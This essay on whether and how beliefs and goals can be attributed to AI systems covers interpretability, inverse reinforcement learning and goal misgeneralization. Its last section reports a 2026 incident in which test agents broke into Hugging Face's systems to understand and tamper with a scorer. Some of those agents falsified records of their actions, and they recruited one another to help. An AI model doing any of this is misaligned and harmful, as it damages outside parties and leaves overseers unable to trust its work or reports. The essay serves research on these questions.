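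With the MASK prompts, this request almost always made Gemini drop its character and identify itself as Gemini. With the plain prompts about Qwen, Gemini did so only when the experimenters presented convincing evidence that it couldn't be Qwen, or used contrived prompts like those that get around a model's safety training. But if the system prompt said "Pretend you are Qwen", Gemini returned to its usual identity when told to stop. Smith and colleagues conclude that the plain prompt is better described as changing Gemini's belief about itself than as making it lie.

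They consider the objection that Gemini was only obeying its instructions, and reply that "Pretend you are Qwen" is also an instruction but doesn't have the same effect. This reply isn't quite enough, because "You can stop role-playing now" cancels an instruction to pretend but not "Your name is Qwen". A model that had no view about its identity and followed every instruction still in force would behave the same way.

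The content of Gemini's belief would also be ambiguous. Gemini might believe, truly, that the assistant in this conversation is named Qwen, since a company that builds a chatbot on Gemini can call it whatever it likes. Or it might believe, falsely, that the program producing the text is Qwen. The experimenters found a similar ambiguity when they asked Gemini whether it was likely to receive such a prompt, because Gemini tended to take "you" to mean any AI assistant. When they reworded the question to refer only to the model being asked, most of the models they tested still called the prompts plausible in most cases.

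It might help to give the model a task in which the difference matters, such as preparing a long file for itself to read, with the manuals for both Gemini and Qwen available. If it consistently followed the Qwen manual, this would support attributing the false belief that it is Qwen. But if its choice depended on small changes in the wording of the task, neither attribution would predict its behaviour better than the other. There might then be no fact about which of the two it believed, just as the islander's hesitation over the hare left it open whether "gavagai" meant "rabbit".

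### Belief with an asterisk

Since these tests look only at what a model does, we need to know whether that could ever be enough for belief. *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* develops Schwitzgebel's earlier account of belief as a pattern of dispositions. Superficialism, his name for the general view, holds that belief depends only on surface facts like these dispositions, not on the structure of the brain or program behind them. He thinks most of us already take this view of personality, counting someone who reliably acts and feels like an extravert as an extravert, whatever is going on in her neurons.

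Schwitzgebel's main argument is about what we need the word "belief" for. Suppose Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous. Jordan has all the same dispositions but a very different inner structure, so a theorist insists that Jordan only "schmelieves" it. We would soon want a word for what Trina and Jordan have in common, because it is our reason not to give either of them plaid dungarees for a birthday. Schwitzgebel thinks "belief" is that word, or should be. The argument is persuasive for a case like Jordan's, but less so for Block's lookup-table machine.

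In Schwitzgebel's own version, the surface includes conscious experience, such as surprise at being wrong. People disagree about whether any AI system could have such experiences, and he expects the disagreement to last. He therefore introduces belief\*, belief without any claim about consciousness. He gives five conditions for a language model to have belief\*, which we can apply to the belief\* that Paris is the capital of France.

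| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| It consistently gives the proposition when someone asks directly | It answers "Paris" however we word the question |
| It often gives the proposition when it is relevant to something else | It mentions that Paris is the capital when explaining why the ministries are there |
| It rarely denies the proposition or anything that plainly follows from it, and rarely claims not to know | It doesn't name Lyon, or tell us to look it up |
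| It commonly draws obvious conclusions when they matter | Knowing that an embassy is in the capital, it sends a traveller to Paris |
| All this is fairly stable unless new evidence comes up | It gives the same answers after a long chat about cheese |

Schwitzgebel thinks language models do very well on widely known facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France, so it is reasonable to say that they believe\* them. They did worse on less familiar facts when he was writing. In March 2025, he asked Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It first answered iron. It then correctly worked out that the atomic number must be 27 and called element 27 iron, but went on to list iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and concluded that the answer was cobalt. An output like this fits neither "it believes\* that the answer is iron" nor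 "it believes\* that the answer is cobalt". Models have improved a great deal since then, so the example illustrates this kind of failure but isn't evidence of where today's models fail.

The conditions have no sharp boundaries. Schwitzgebel says an attribution of belief\* need only be good enough for the purpose at hand, and he holds the same view about attributing beliefs to people. Like his earlier account, the conditions take content for granted. They depend on whether a model produces the proposition that Paris is the capital of France, or text with a similar content. If the words mean nothing when a model produces them, no model has met even the first condition.

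### Whether the outputs mean anything

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models can't have them.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin with ambiguity. In their example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal, and tells her friends that a bat is stuck there. Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so her friends think she means the cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said was false. If so, her intention settled what "bat" meant, even though her friends had a good reason to interpret her differently. They argue that the point applies to words in general, because any string of letters could have had countless meanings and a speaker has to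 pick out one set of conventions rather than another.

The intentions they require are modest enough that a child can have them without any concept of intention or meaning. Sita intends to say that there is an animal in the window if her thought about the animal explains why she says it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that language models have even these intentions. A model turns the letters of "bat" into the same vector, or list of numbers, whichever kind of bat the text is about. Its training teaches it which tokens tend to follow which others, and the same kind of network can be trained on proteins or brain scans without any change in how it operates.

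The argument from the single vector is weak because the two uses of "bat" share a vector only at the start of processing. Each layer then changes the vector based on the surrounding words, so the results for "cricket bat" and "fruit bat" differ. If one of these later states explains why a model goes on to write about wings instead of willow, it plays a role similar to that of Sita's thought. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that we could also interpret the later vectors in countless ways, but the same is true of the activity in Sita's brain. If her thought is about animals because she has seen some, the important difference between her and the model is her contact with the world, not her intentions, which get their content from that contact.

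Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model doesn't need such contact itself. In their example, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt it, Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and later tells her teacher so. In fact, Gödel proved it. Lucy has never met Peano, and her only belief about him is false, yet her statement is clearly about Peano. She can refer to him because she picked up his name from people who already used it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that a model is trained on words with the same sort of history, so its uses of "Peano" can refer to Peano too.

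Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with an example from Kripke. If Kripke hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark, he isn't referring to the emperor, because he doesn't intend to use the name as other people do. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that some such intention may be necessary, but think it must be very slight and see no clear argument that a model couldn't have it. Perhaps we should require no more of Lucy. She doesn't decide to defer to anyone, and would just go on using the name as she found it. A model does the same with "Napoleon", though if someone gives that name to an aardvark, the model can use it that way for the rest of the conversation.

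Another of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's arguments resembles Putnam's permutation argument. They imagine a community that writes the same texts we do but means something different by them. A model trained on those texts would have the same internal numbers and give the same outputs as one trained on ours. They conclude that the model isn't sensitive to meaning. But the coin machine's state also changed its meaning in Panama, though nothing inside the machine changed. If history and surroundings help to fix content, two identical models can produce the same words with different meanings. The thought experiment shows that a model's internal numbers don't settle by themselves what its words mean, and Mandelkern and Linzen never claimed that they did.

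The history of a word's use can't fully settle what a language model means by it either, since people have used "bat" for both animals and sports equipment. Suppose we ask a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it answers that bats can. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think there is no fact about what "bats" means here. On their view, we pretend that a competent speaker wrote the answer and choose the meaning that is likely to teach us something, as we might if an ant crawling in the sand happened to trace a sentence. This is a very broad claim of indeterminacy. The comparison with the ant seems wrong, though, because the ant would have left the same trail whatever we had asked, whereas the chatbot would have written something else if we had asked about cricket. The animal interpretation also predicts that the chatbot will answer a follow-up question by talking about caves and insects. Dennett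 would say that this makes it the right interpretation, and we don't seem to need the pretence.

### What causes a state and what it causes

If behaviour leaves a model's beliefs in doubt, we might hope to find them in its internal states. We can record and change any number inside a model as it runs, but we don't have this kind of access to people's brains. Chalmers calls for propositional interpretability, which means explaining an AI system's mechanisms in terms of attitudes to propositions. The long-term aim would be a "thought log" that lists a system's important attitudes as they change. A chess program's log might record the goal of winning, a probability of 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move. A list of active concepts would not be enough, because "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether a system is representing "kill humans" or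 "don't kill humans". Nor would the list show whether the proposition is the system's goal or just something it believes other people want.

To write such a log, we need a theory of which internal states have which contents. Chalmers thinks most theories rely on information (what a state correlates with), use (what the state goes on to do), or both. If a state normally occurs when there is a cat in the input, this suggests that it represents cats. It also suggests this if strengthening the state makes the system write about cats or look for them. In the dispute about the frog, Neander relied mainly on information and Millikan on use.

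Judging by information and judging by use can also lead to different conclusions about what a model represents. In 2024, researchers found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to passages about the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it. When they strengthened the pattern, the model began to write obsessively about that bridge. But other bridges can activate the pattern too. Judging by use, we would say that it represents the Golden Gate Bridge and misfires when the text is about a different one, whereas judging by information, we might say that it represents bridges of roughly that sort and has made no mistake. Measuring how strongly every bridge activates the pattern would not tell us which responses to count as errors. This looks like a real case of indeterminacy, though a narrow one, because nobody would suggest that the pattern represents something unrelated to bridges.

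Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello, then trained a probe, a simple program that tries to read a particular fact from the network's activity. The probe could distinguish black discs from white ones on a given square. When the experimenters changed the activity from the "black" pattern to the "white" one, the network chose moves that suited a white disc. Even so, the pattern might represent whose disc it is rather than its colour. On black's turns, a disc is black exactly when it belongs to the player about to move. This is underdetermination rather than indeterminacy, because we can distinguish the two interpretations by comparing the network's activity on black's turns and on white's.

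Changing a model's internal state can also show that a belief guides some of its answers but not others. Meng and colleagues located activity in the middle of a language model that helped it to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and altered the model so that it answered "Rome". The altered model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. Yet according to Chalmers, later work found that such changes often don't carry over when the sentence is reversed, so the model doesn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". By Schwitzgebel's conditions, the altered model is somewhere between believing\* and not believing\* that the tower is in Rome, so looking inside it leaves us with the same kind of doubt as we had about Geraldine.

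Some beliefs may also have no corresponding internal state for a probe to find. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often wins by discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent could usefully predict its play by assuming that it likes them. But the program may search through thousands of possible moves each time without any internal representation of a discovered attack. Smith and colleagues don't think language models work quite this way. But the example shows that failing to find a representation doesn't prove an attribution false, at least for someone who accepts the intentional stance.

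### Two explanations of one network

Even when we know everything about a network, more than one account of its reasoning may fit the facts. Suppose a small network computes whether exactly one of two lamps is on. One of its layers contains three numbers: *a* is 1 if the left lamp is on, *b* is 1 if the right lamp is on, and *c* is 1 if both are on. Each is 0 otherwise. The output is *a* + *b* − 2*c*.

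We could say that the network computes whether at least one lamp is on (*a* + *b* − *c*) and whether both are (*c*), then subtracts the second value from the first. We could also say that it computes whether only the left lamp is on (*a* − *c*) and whether only the right one is (*b* − *c*), then adds the two values.

| Lamps on | At least one | Both | Only left | Only right | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
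| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A probe could read any of these quantities from the layer. Changing the layer doesn't help us choose between the accounts either. If we add 1 to *a* and leave the other numbers alone, "at least one" and "only left" both go up by 1, and both accounts predict that the output will too. Their predictions also match for every other change, because both sums equal *a* + *b* − 2*c*. We might prefer an account that mentions only *a*, *b* and *c*, but in a real language model each number usually helps represent many things at once, so it isn't obvious that we should start from the individual numbers.

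If the two accounts are meant to describe which intermediate conclusions the network drew, nothing about the network makes one of them right, and a thought log would have to contain arbitrary choices. But the output is the same on both accounts, and it is correct when exactly one lamp is on. So this kind of indeterminacy affects the steps in a system's reasoning but need not affect the belief at the end of it.

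Reinterpreting the numbers seems more threatening. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that a circuit whose output is 1 only when both inputs are 1 need not have anything to do with the word "and". We can even read the same circuit as computing "or" if we take 1 to mean "false" and 0 to mean "true", because its output is then false only when both inputs are false. Yet the difference disappears once we connect the circuit to the lamps, so that each input is 1 when its lamp is on and 0 when it is off. On the "and" reading, an output of 1 means that both lamps are on. On the "or" reading, it means that "at least one lamp is off" is false, so again both lamps are on. The two readings describe the same facts in different ways, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do for temperature. Connections to the world can therefore remove an apparent indeterminacy that we could not resolve by studying the circuit alone.

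### Implanted facts and accepted answers

We might try to avoid the problem by giving a model a belief ourselves. Researchers do this by writing many documents about an imaginary world in which some false claim is true, and training the model further on them. In 2025, Slocum and colleagues studied how deeply models believe facts implanted this way. According to Smith and colleagues, they found that the method works only some of the time and is more likely to fail when the claim is implausible. So we can't assume that a model believes something because its developers trained it to, and we still have to test it as we would any other model.

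Testing whether a model believes an implanted claim requires more than asking it. Someone who has read the Sherlock Holmes stories will say that Holmes lives in Baker Street, but she won't write to him there. A model could likewise have learned that the claim is true in an imaginary world without taking it to be true of ours. Smith and colleagues suggest choosing beliefs that affect more than the model's assertions. They mention models trained to treat the user as a man or a woman without revealing this directly, where the belief still shows in the advice the models give. The problem here is underdetermination rather than indeterminacy, since a model that believes the implanted claim should behave differently in some situations from one that has only learned to repeat it.

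In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that no training method that relies on feedback and depends only on an AI system's behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if the feedback is always correct during training. They imagine a system that reads weather reports with figures for temperature, rainfall and wind, and answers questions about the weather. Its developers want it to report its own best guess even about things they can't check, such as whether the sun was shining, but it could instead learn to give whatever answer the evaluators would accept.

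The proof shows only that such training can't guarantee an honest system, not that honest systems are unlikely. Nor does it show that there is no fact about what the system believes. Friedl and colleagues assume there is one, because they treat a system's beliefs as its internal causal model of the world. Someone who relies only on the intentional stance can also distinguish an honest system from one that reports what its evaluators expect, because the two would behave differently in some circumstances. Suppose the wind gauge jams after training and the evaluators don't know. The honest system infers from the other figures that it was windy and says so, whereas the other reports no wind, as the evaluators expect.

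The meaning of "windy" in the second system's answers is less clear. During training, "it was windy" and "the evaluators would accept that it was windy" were true on the same occasions, like "fly" and "small dark moving thing" in the perfect pond. Asking what the training selected for raises the frog's problem again, because the answers earned a reward because the evaluators accepted them, and the evaluators accepted them because they were true. When the gauge jams, the system is wrong if the content is about the wind but right if it is about the evaluators, although in the second case it still misleads anyone who thinks it is describing the weather.

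## Attributing goals to AI systems

The weather system's behaviour during training could not show whether it was reporting the wind or reporting what its evaluators would accept. Goals raise the same difficulty, because different goals can produce the same behaviour. But for goals we can say quite exactly how much behaviour leaves open, because machine learning has a formal stand-in for a goal, the reward function. It gives each state or action a number, and a system with that goal tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers try to infer a reward function from behaviour. Inverse planning, which Baker and colleagues used to model how people judge a moving dot, is closely related.

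Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described all the reward functions for which a given behaviour is optimal. These always include a reward of zero for every outcome, which is useless because, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, it makes all behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell therefore looked for the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes a reward of zero everywhere, but it assumes that the system is good at achieving its goals.

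### One choice, three interpretations

Suppose a robot always goes left at a fork with a charging point on the left and an open door on the right. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) divide an interpretation of such a robot into a reward function and a planner, which is the rule that turns rewards into actions, including any biases and mistakes. At least three combinations of planner and reward function fit the robot's behavior perfectly.

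| Interpretation | Reward for left | Reward for right | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Take the action with the highest reward |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Take the action with the lowest reward |
| No preference | 0 | 0 | Go left, whatever the rewards are |

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any behaviour, however complicated, if we choose the right planner.

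Watching the robot for longer doesn't help us identify its preferences. If we move the charging point to the right and the robot follows it, we can say that it likes charging and chooses well, that it hates charging and chooses as badly as possible, or that it has no preferences and a planner that sends it to the charging point. The proof holds even if the observer knows what the system would do in every possible state, which leaves no further behaviour to observe.

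A natural reply is to prefer the simplest interpretation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Take any interpretation that fits the behaviour, sensible or not. Running its planner on its reward function gives us the behaviour, and a few more lines of program turn the behaviour into any of the three kinds of interpretation in the table. To get the rational one, for example, we give a reward of 1 to whatever the system does and 0 to everything else. If the extra lines have length *c*, then

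length of each of the three ≤ length of any interpretation that fits + *c*.

A sensible interpretation can therefore never be shorter than these three by more than *c*. It also can't be much shorter than its reversal, since we can reverse the planner and the reward function by adding two minus signs.

The proof requires a programming language in which *c* is small. Someone could design a language that gives the sensible interpretation the shortest possible name, but they would have to know which interpretation that was. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that a sensible interpretation of a person would be much longer than the three in the table. In one study they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for various goods. A sensible planner would have to include this bias, its exact strength, and the reason it seems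 to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

If we are wrong about someone's goals, we may harm her by trying to help. Suppose a machine has to choose left or right for a woman, and its only information is that one option is worth 1 to her and the other −1. The wrong choice leaves her 2 units worse off than the right one. If the machine picks left with probability *q*, its expected loss is 2*q* when she wants right and 2(1 − *q*) when she wants left. One of these is always at least 1, so the machine can't guarantee an expected loss below half the worst possible loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem to the same effect.

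None of this should make us doubt that the robot wants to charge. Lewis's principles exclude the anti-rational interpretation, because the desires it attributes give the robot no good reason for anything it does. The interpretation without preferences just describes the behaviour, as we might from the design stance, so it is hardly a rival account of the robot's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people agree quite well about what other people want, and conclude that we share assumptions about rationality that we didn't learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions. Lewis would say that such assumptions are part of what we mean by "want".

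But these assumptions are less helpful when someone is only slightly irrational. The digits may have made the buyers misjudge how much the chocolate was worth to them, or changed how much it was worth to them. Either way, the buyers act reasonably on the whole, and it isn't clear that there is a fact about which happened.

### What behaviour reveals once we assume a planner

In most work on inferring rewards, researchers assume a particular planner and ask what remains undetermined about the reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) gives exact answers for several planners, assuming unlimited data.

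If the robot always takes the best action, we learn only which action is best. Rewards of 1 and 0 fit what it does, and so do 100 and 0, or 3 and 2. A robot that sometimes makes mistakes tells us more. Suppose that it goes left 88 per cent of the time and that, as with the agent in the corridor, the probability of each action is proportional to e^(β × reward). Then

β × (reward for left − reward for right) = ln(0.88 / 0.12) ≈ 2.

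If we know that β is 1, we can infer that the rewards differ by 2, but not whether they are, say, 2 and 0 or 5 and 3. If we don't know β, we can't tell how large the difference is, because a robot with a strong preference that chooses carelessly can behave just like one with a weak preference that chooses carefully.

When a task takes several steps, we can also change the rewards along the way without changing the behaviour. Suppose we add 5 points whenever the robot enters the kitchen and take them away when it leaves or the task ends. Every route from the hall now earns what it earned before. In general, we can give each state *s* any number Φ(*s*) we like, with zero for states that end the task, and use

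new reward = old reward + γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state),

where γ is the factor by which the robot discounts rewards that come one step later. Two interpreters could therefore disagree about whether the robot likes being in the kitchen and never disagree about what it will do. As with Celsius and Fahrenheit, a formula takes us from one attribution to the other.

Some differences between rewards show up only when the surroundings change. Suppose the robot can press a button that gives it a red or a blue ball with equal probability.

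| Value of red | Value of blue | Average when half are red | Average when 90% are red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

As long as half the balls are red, all three attributions predict the same behaviour. If someone refills the machine with mostly red balls, the attributions may lead to different predictions about whether the robot will keep pressing the button. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any action whose consequences have changed, the old behaviour is compatible with any average reward. This is underdetermination rather than indeterminacy, however, since we can refill the machine and watch what the robot does. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch also studied what can be inferred about the reward function from a noisy planner's behaviour, and showed that combining observations from several environments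 rules out more reward functions.

How much these problems matter depends on why we are attributing the goal. If we only want another robot to do the same job in the same building, any reward function that makes the same actions best will do. If we want to know what a person cares about, we also risk assuming the wrong planner. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that most methods assume people discount the future at a constant rate, although much evidence suggests they don't. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which assuming the wrong planner led to large errors in the inferred reward.

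### Measuring how well a goal predicts

So far we have assumed that the system has some goal. Dennett would say we should attribute one only if doing so helps us predict the system, and two groups of researchers have turned this test into a calculation.

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two hypotheses about a system. If it is a device, it follows some rule that takes it from its inputs to its next action. If it is an agent, it has some goal and usually takes the best action for reaching it. Each hypothesis covers many rules or goals, so we average over them to find how probable it makes the observed behaviour. If we start by thinking the two equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

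P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device rules could use only the triangle's last move and the contents of the square in front of it. The possible goals were the four balloons. The numbers in the table are the negative logarithm of the probability each hypothesis gave to the triangle's moves, so a lower number means a better prediction.

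| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Headed for one balloon, then went to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the triangle that went straight to a balloon, the difference of 6.85 means the path is about 900 times as probable under the agent hypothesis as under the device hypothesis. The score for the triangle that changed direction assumes that agents can switch goals. Without that assumption, the agent hypothesis scored 92.1, worse than the device hypothesis. Both hypotheses predicted the random path badly, and the test gives it a 92 per cent probability of coming from a device only because there is no third option.

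The results depend on which rules and goals are on the lists. The triangle that turned at walls might count as an agent if "stay away from walls" were a possible goal. The triangle that went to a balloon might count as a device if a device could contain a map and a program for finding the shortest route. Orseau and colleagues point out that if we measure simplicity by program length alone, any agent is also a device whose description is longer by the fixed length of such a program. That extra length is the *c* in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof. One way to distinguish the two hypotheses is to count a program's running time as well as its length. Dennett could accept that, since he thinks whether a stance is worth taking depends partly on how much effort its predictions require.

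MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare a goal with pure chance instead. They assume that the system pursues a given goal with some degree of reliability β, choose the β that predicts its actions best, and calculate

score = average of [ln(probability the goal gave to the action) − ln(probability chance gave to it)],

added up over all the system's decisions. In their example, a mouse sees some cheese on the left or right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. Chance gives each direction a probability of 0.5, and the logarithm of 0.5 is −0.69. The best β gives a probability of 0.8 to going towards the cheese, so the average logarithm is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. The mouse's score is therefore 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the highest possible for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moved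 at random would score 0.

A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues allow β to be negative because the score is meant to measure how unlikely it is that the mouse succeeds or fails by accident. They mention that we could give such a mouse a negative score instead. So a high score for "wants cheese" doesn't by itself distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that wants to avoid it, although we can tell by looking at which way the mouse goes.

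The score also depends on how hard the goal is to achieve. MacDermott and colleagues ran a simulated agent in a small grid with a cliff and enlarged the area that counted as its goal from one square to four. The agent acted perfectly for each goal, but its score fell as the area grew, because more ways of acting would have done well. When they used a neural network to find the goal that best predicted the same actions, the score stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest squares of the area, so its actions were consistent with the narrower goal of reaching only those squares.

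A high score can also be too easy to get, because any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the top score for the goal of performing exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would tell us little. A low score isn't conclusive either, because the system may be pursuing something we didn't think to measure. The score also covers only situations like those we have observed, in which two goals may predict the same actions and so get the same score.

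### The coin or the end of the level

The best-known example of two goals that fit the same behaviour comes from an agent trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained the agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. On those levels, "it wants the coin" and "it wants to reach the end" predict the same behaviour. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

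Later experiments confirmed this. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the test with the coin in the middle of the level, and the agent typically ran past it. But an agent that had trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it wherever it was. *CoinRun* (2023) shows why we shouldn't judge an agent's goal by its success alone. Its agent had trained with the coin always on the right, and when the coin could be anywhere, it still got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels. But a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent mostly touched the coin because the coin was in its way, and its small advantage may only mean that it was better at staying alive.

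During training, the agent was like the frog in the perfect pond, where every small dark moving thing is a fly. Philosophers had to imagine that pond, but the experimenters could build the levels, train an agent in them and then move the coin away from the end. They could also vary the training history by training other agents with the coin in different places, which nobody can do with a frog's ancestors.

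We attribute goals mainly to predict where a system will direct its efforts, and "it wants to reach the end" does this better than "it wants the coin" in both kinds of level. Someone who thinks that history fixes goals could still say that the agent wants the coin, because it was only ever rewarded for coins, and that it is looking in the wrong place. Testing has not settled the frog's case either, since we still argue about whether its visual state means "food" even though it snaps at pellets. But the appeal to history seems less plausible for the agent than for the frog, because an agent looking for a coin should stop when it finds one, or at least turn aside for one in plain view.

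The test leaves open whether the agent wants to reach the end of the level, to touch the wall there, or just to keep moving right. We could distinguish these goals by testing the agent on a level with a wall in the middle, or on one that ends on the left. If the agent then behaved erratically, there might be no fact about which of them it had wanted.

### Preferences that language models state

We can ask a language model what it prefers, which we couldn't do with the CoinRun agent. The usual method is to describe two outcomes and make the model choose one. According to Skalse and colleagues, enough of these comparisons would determine the reward exactly for everything that can happen, provided that the chooser makes mistakes and we know how the mistakes depend on the rewards. Mistakes help because their frequency shows how much the rewards of two outcomes differ. Without mistakes, we would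 learn little more than how the chooser ranks the outcomes.

The same assumption lets us test whether a model has one set of preferences. Suppose it chooses A over B 73 per cent of the time, and B over C 73 per cent of the time. With β = 1, each percentage corresponds to a difference in value of 1, so A should be worth 2 more than C, and the model should choose A over C about 88 per cent of the time. If it chooses A over C only half the time, no single scale of value fits its answers.

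In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave language models many choices like these and reported that larger models' answers fitted a single scale better than smaller models' did. But in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found that the cultural preferences models seem to express can change with the format of the question.

These findings are compatible, because answers can be coherent within one format and differ in another. For example, a model that always picks the first option will seem indifferent between all outcomes if we average over both orders. That indifference is perfectly coherent, but the model has shown no attitude to the outcomes. Even answers that stayed the same in every format would be a pattern in what the model says, so MacDermott and colleagues' warning about text would apply to them. To attribute a goal, we would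 also want to see the model, given tools and a task, act to bring about the outcomes it says it prefers.

### What the agents in the Hugging Face incident wanted

After an incident in July 2026, investigators had to attribute goals to language models. AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a set of security tasks called ExploitGym had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), says that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that would decide whether the agents had passed. The obvious rival explanation was that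 the agents wanted to steal the answers.

Part of the evidence is the reasoning the agents wrote while deciding what to do, which was included in about 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI provided. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary under the same title, says that the most common reason the agents gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it. Some gave other reasons, such as finding the solution to a particular task or getting credentials that others could share.

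The agents' circumstances support the same interpretation. Many of them were already very confident that their task was impossible. An agent that believes this has little reason to look for a legitimate solution, but it could still hope to pass by fooling the scorer. This is an ordinary use of the intentional stance, and it doesn't depend on trusting what the agents wrote about their motives.

There are reasons to be cautious about the records. In roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents falsified some of the entries showing what they had done. All the cases they saw were small, and the agents were usually trying to deceive the scorer, not people. The agents also seemed uninterested in hiding their reasoning, which makes it better evidence. But the reason an agent wrote down may not be what caused its action. About 700 agents joined the attack, and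 they need not have had the same motive, so "primarily" can be true of most of them without being true of all.

Understanding the scorer may also be only one step in a longer explanation, since the agents presumably wanted to understand it in order to get a passing score. Yet some agents risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments so that the others would learn something. Wijk and colleagues describe a general inclination among the agents to help their peers. An agent that wanted only its own passing score shouldn't have taken such a risk unless it had little to lose. That may have been true of some participants, because the agents that recruited for these experiments looked for others that had nearly used up their budget.

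We could learn more by running similar agents in a sealed copy of the test. If we gave them a full description of the scorer at the start, only agents that wanted the answers, rather than to understand the scorer, would still have a reason to look for it elsewhere. If agents were willing to help even when they still had a good chance of passing, it would be hard to describe them as wanting only their own success. But if their behavior depended on small changes in the instructions, there might be no fact about what they wanted in general.
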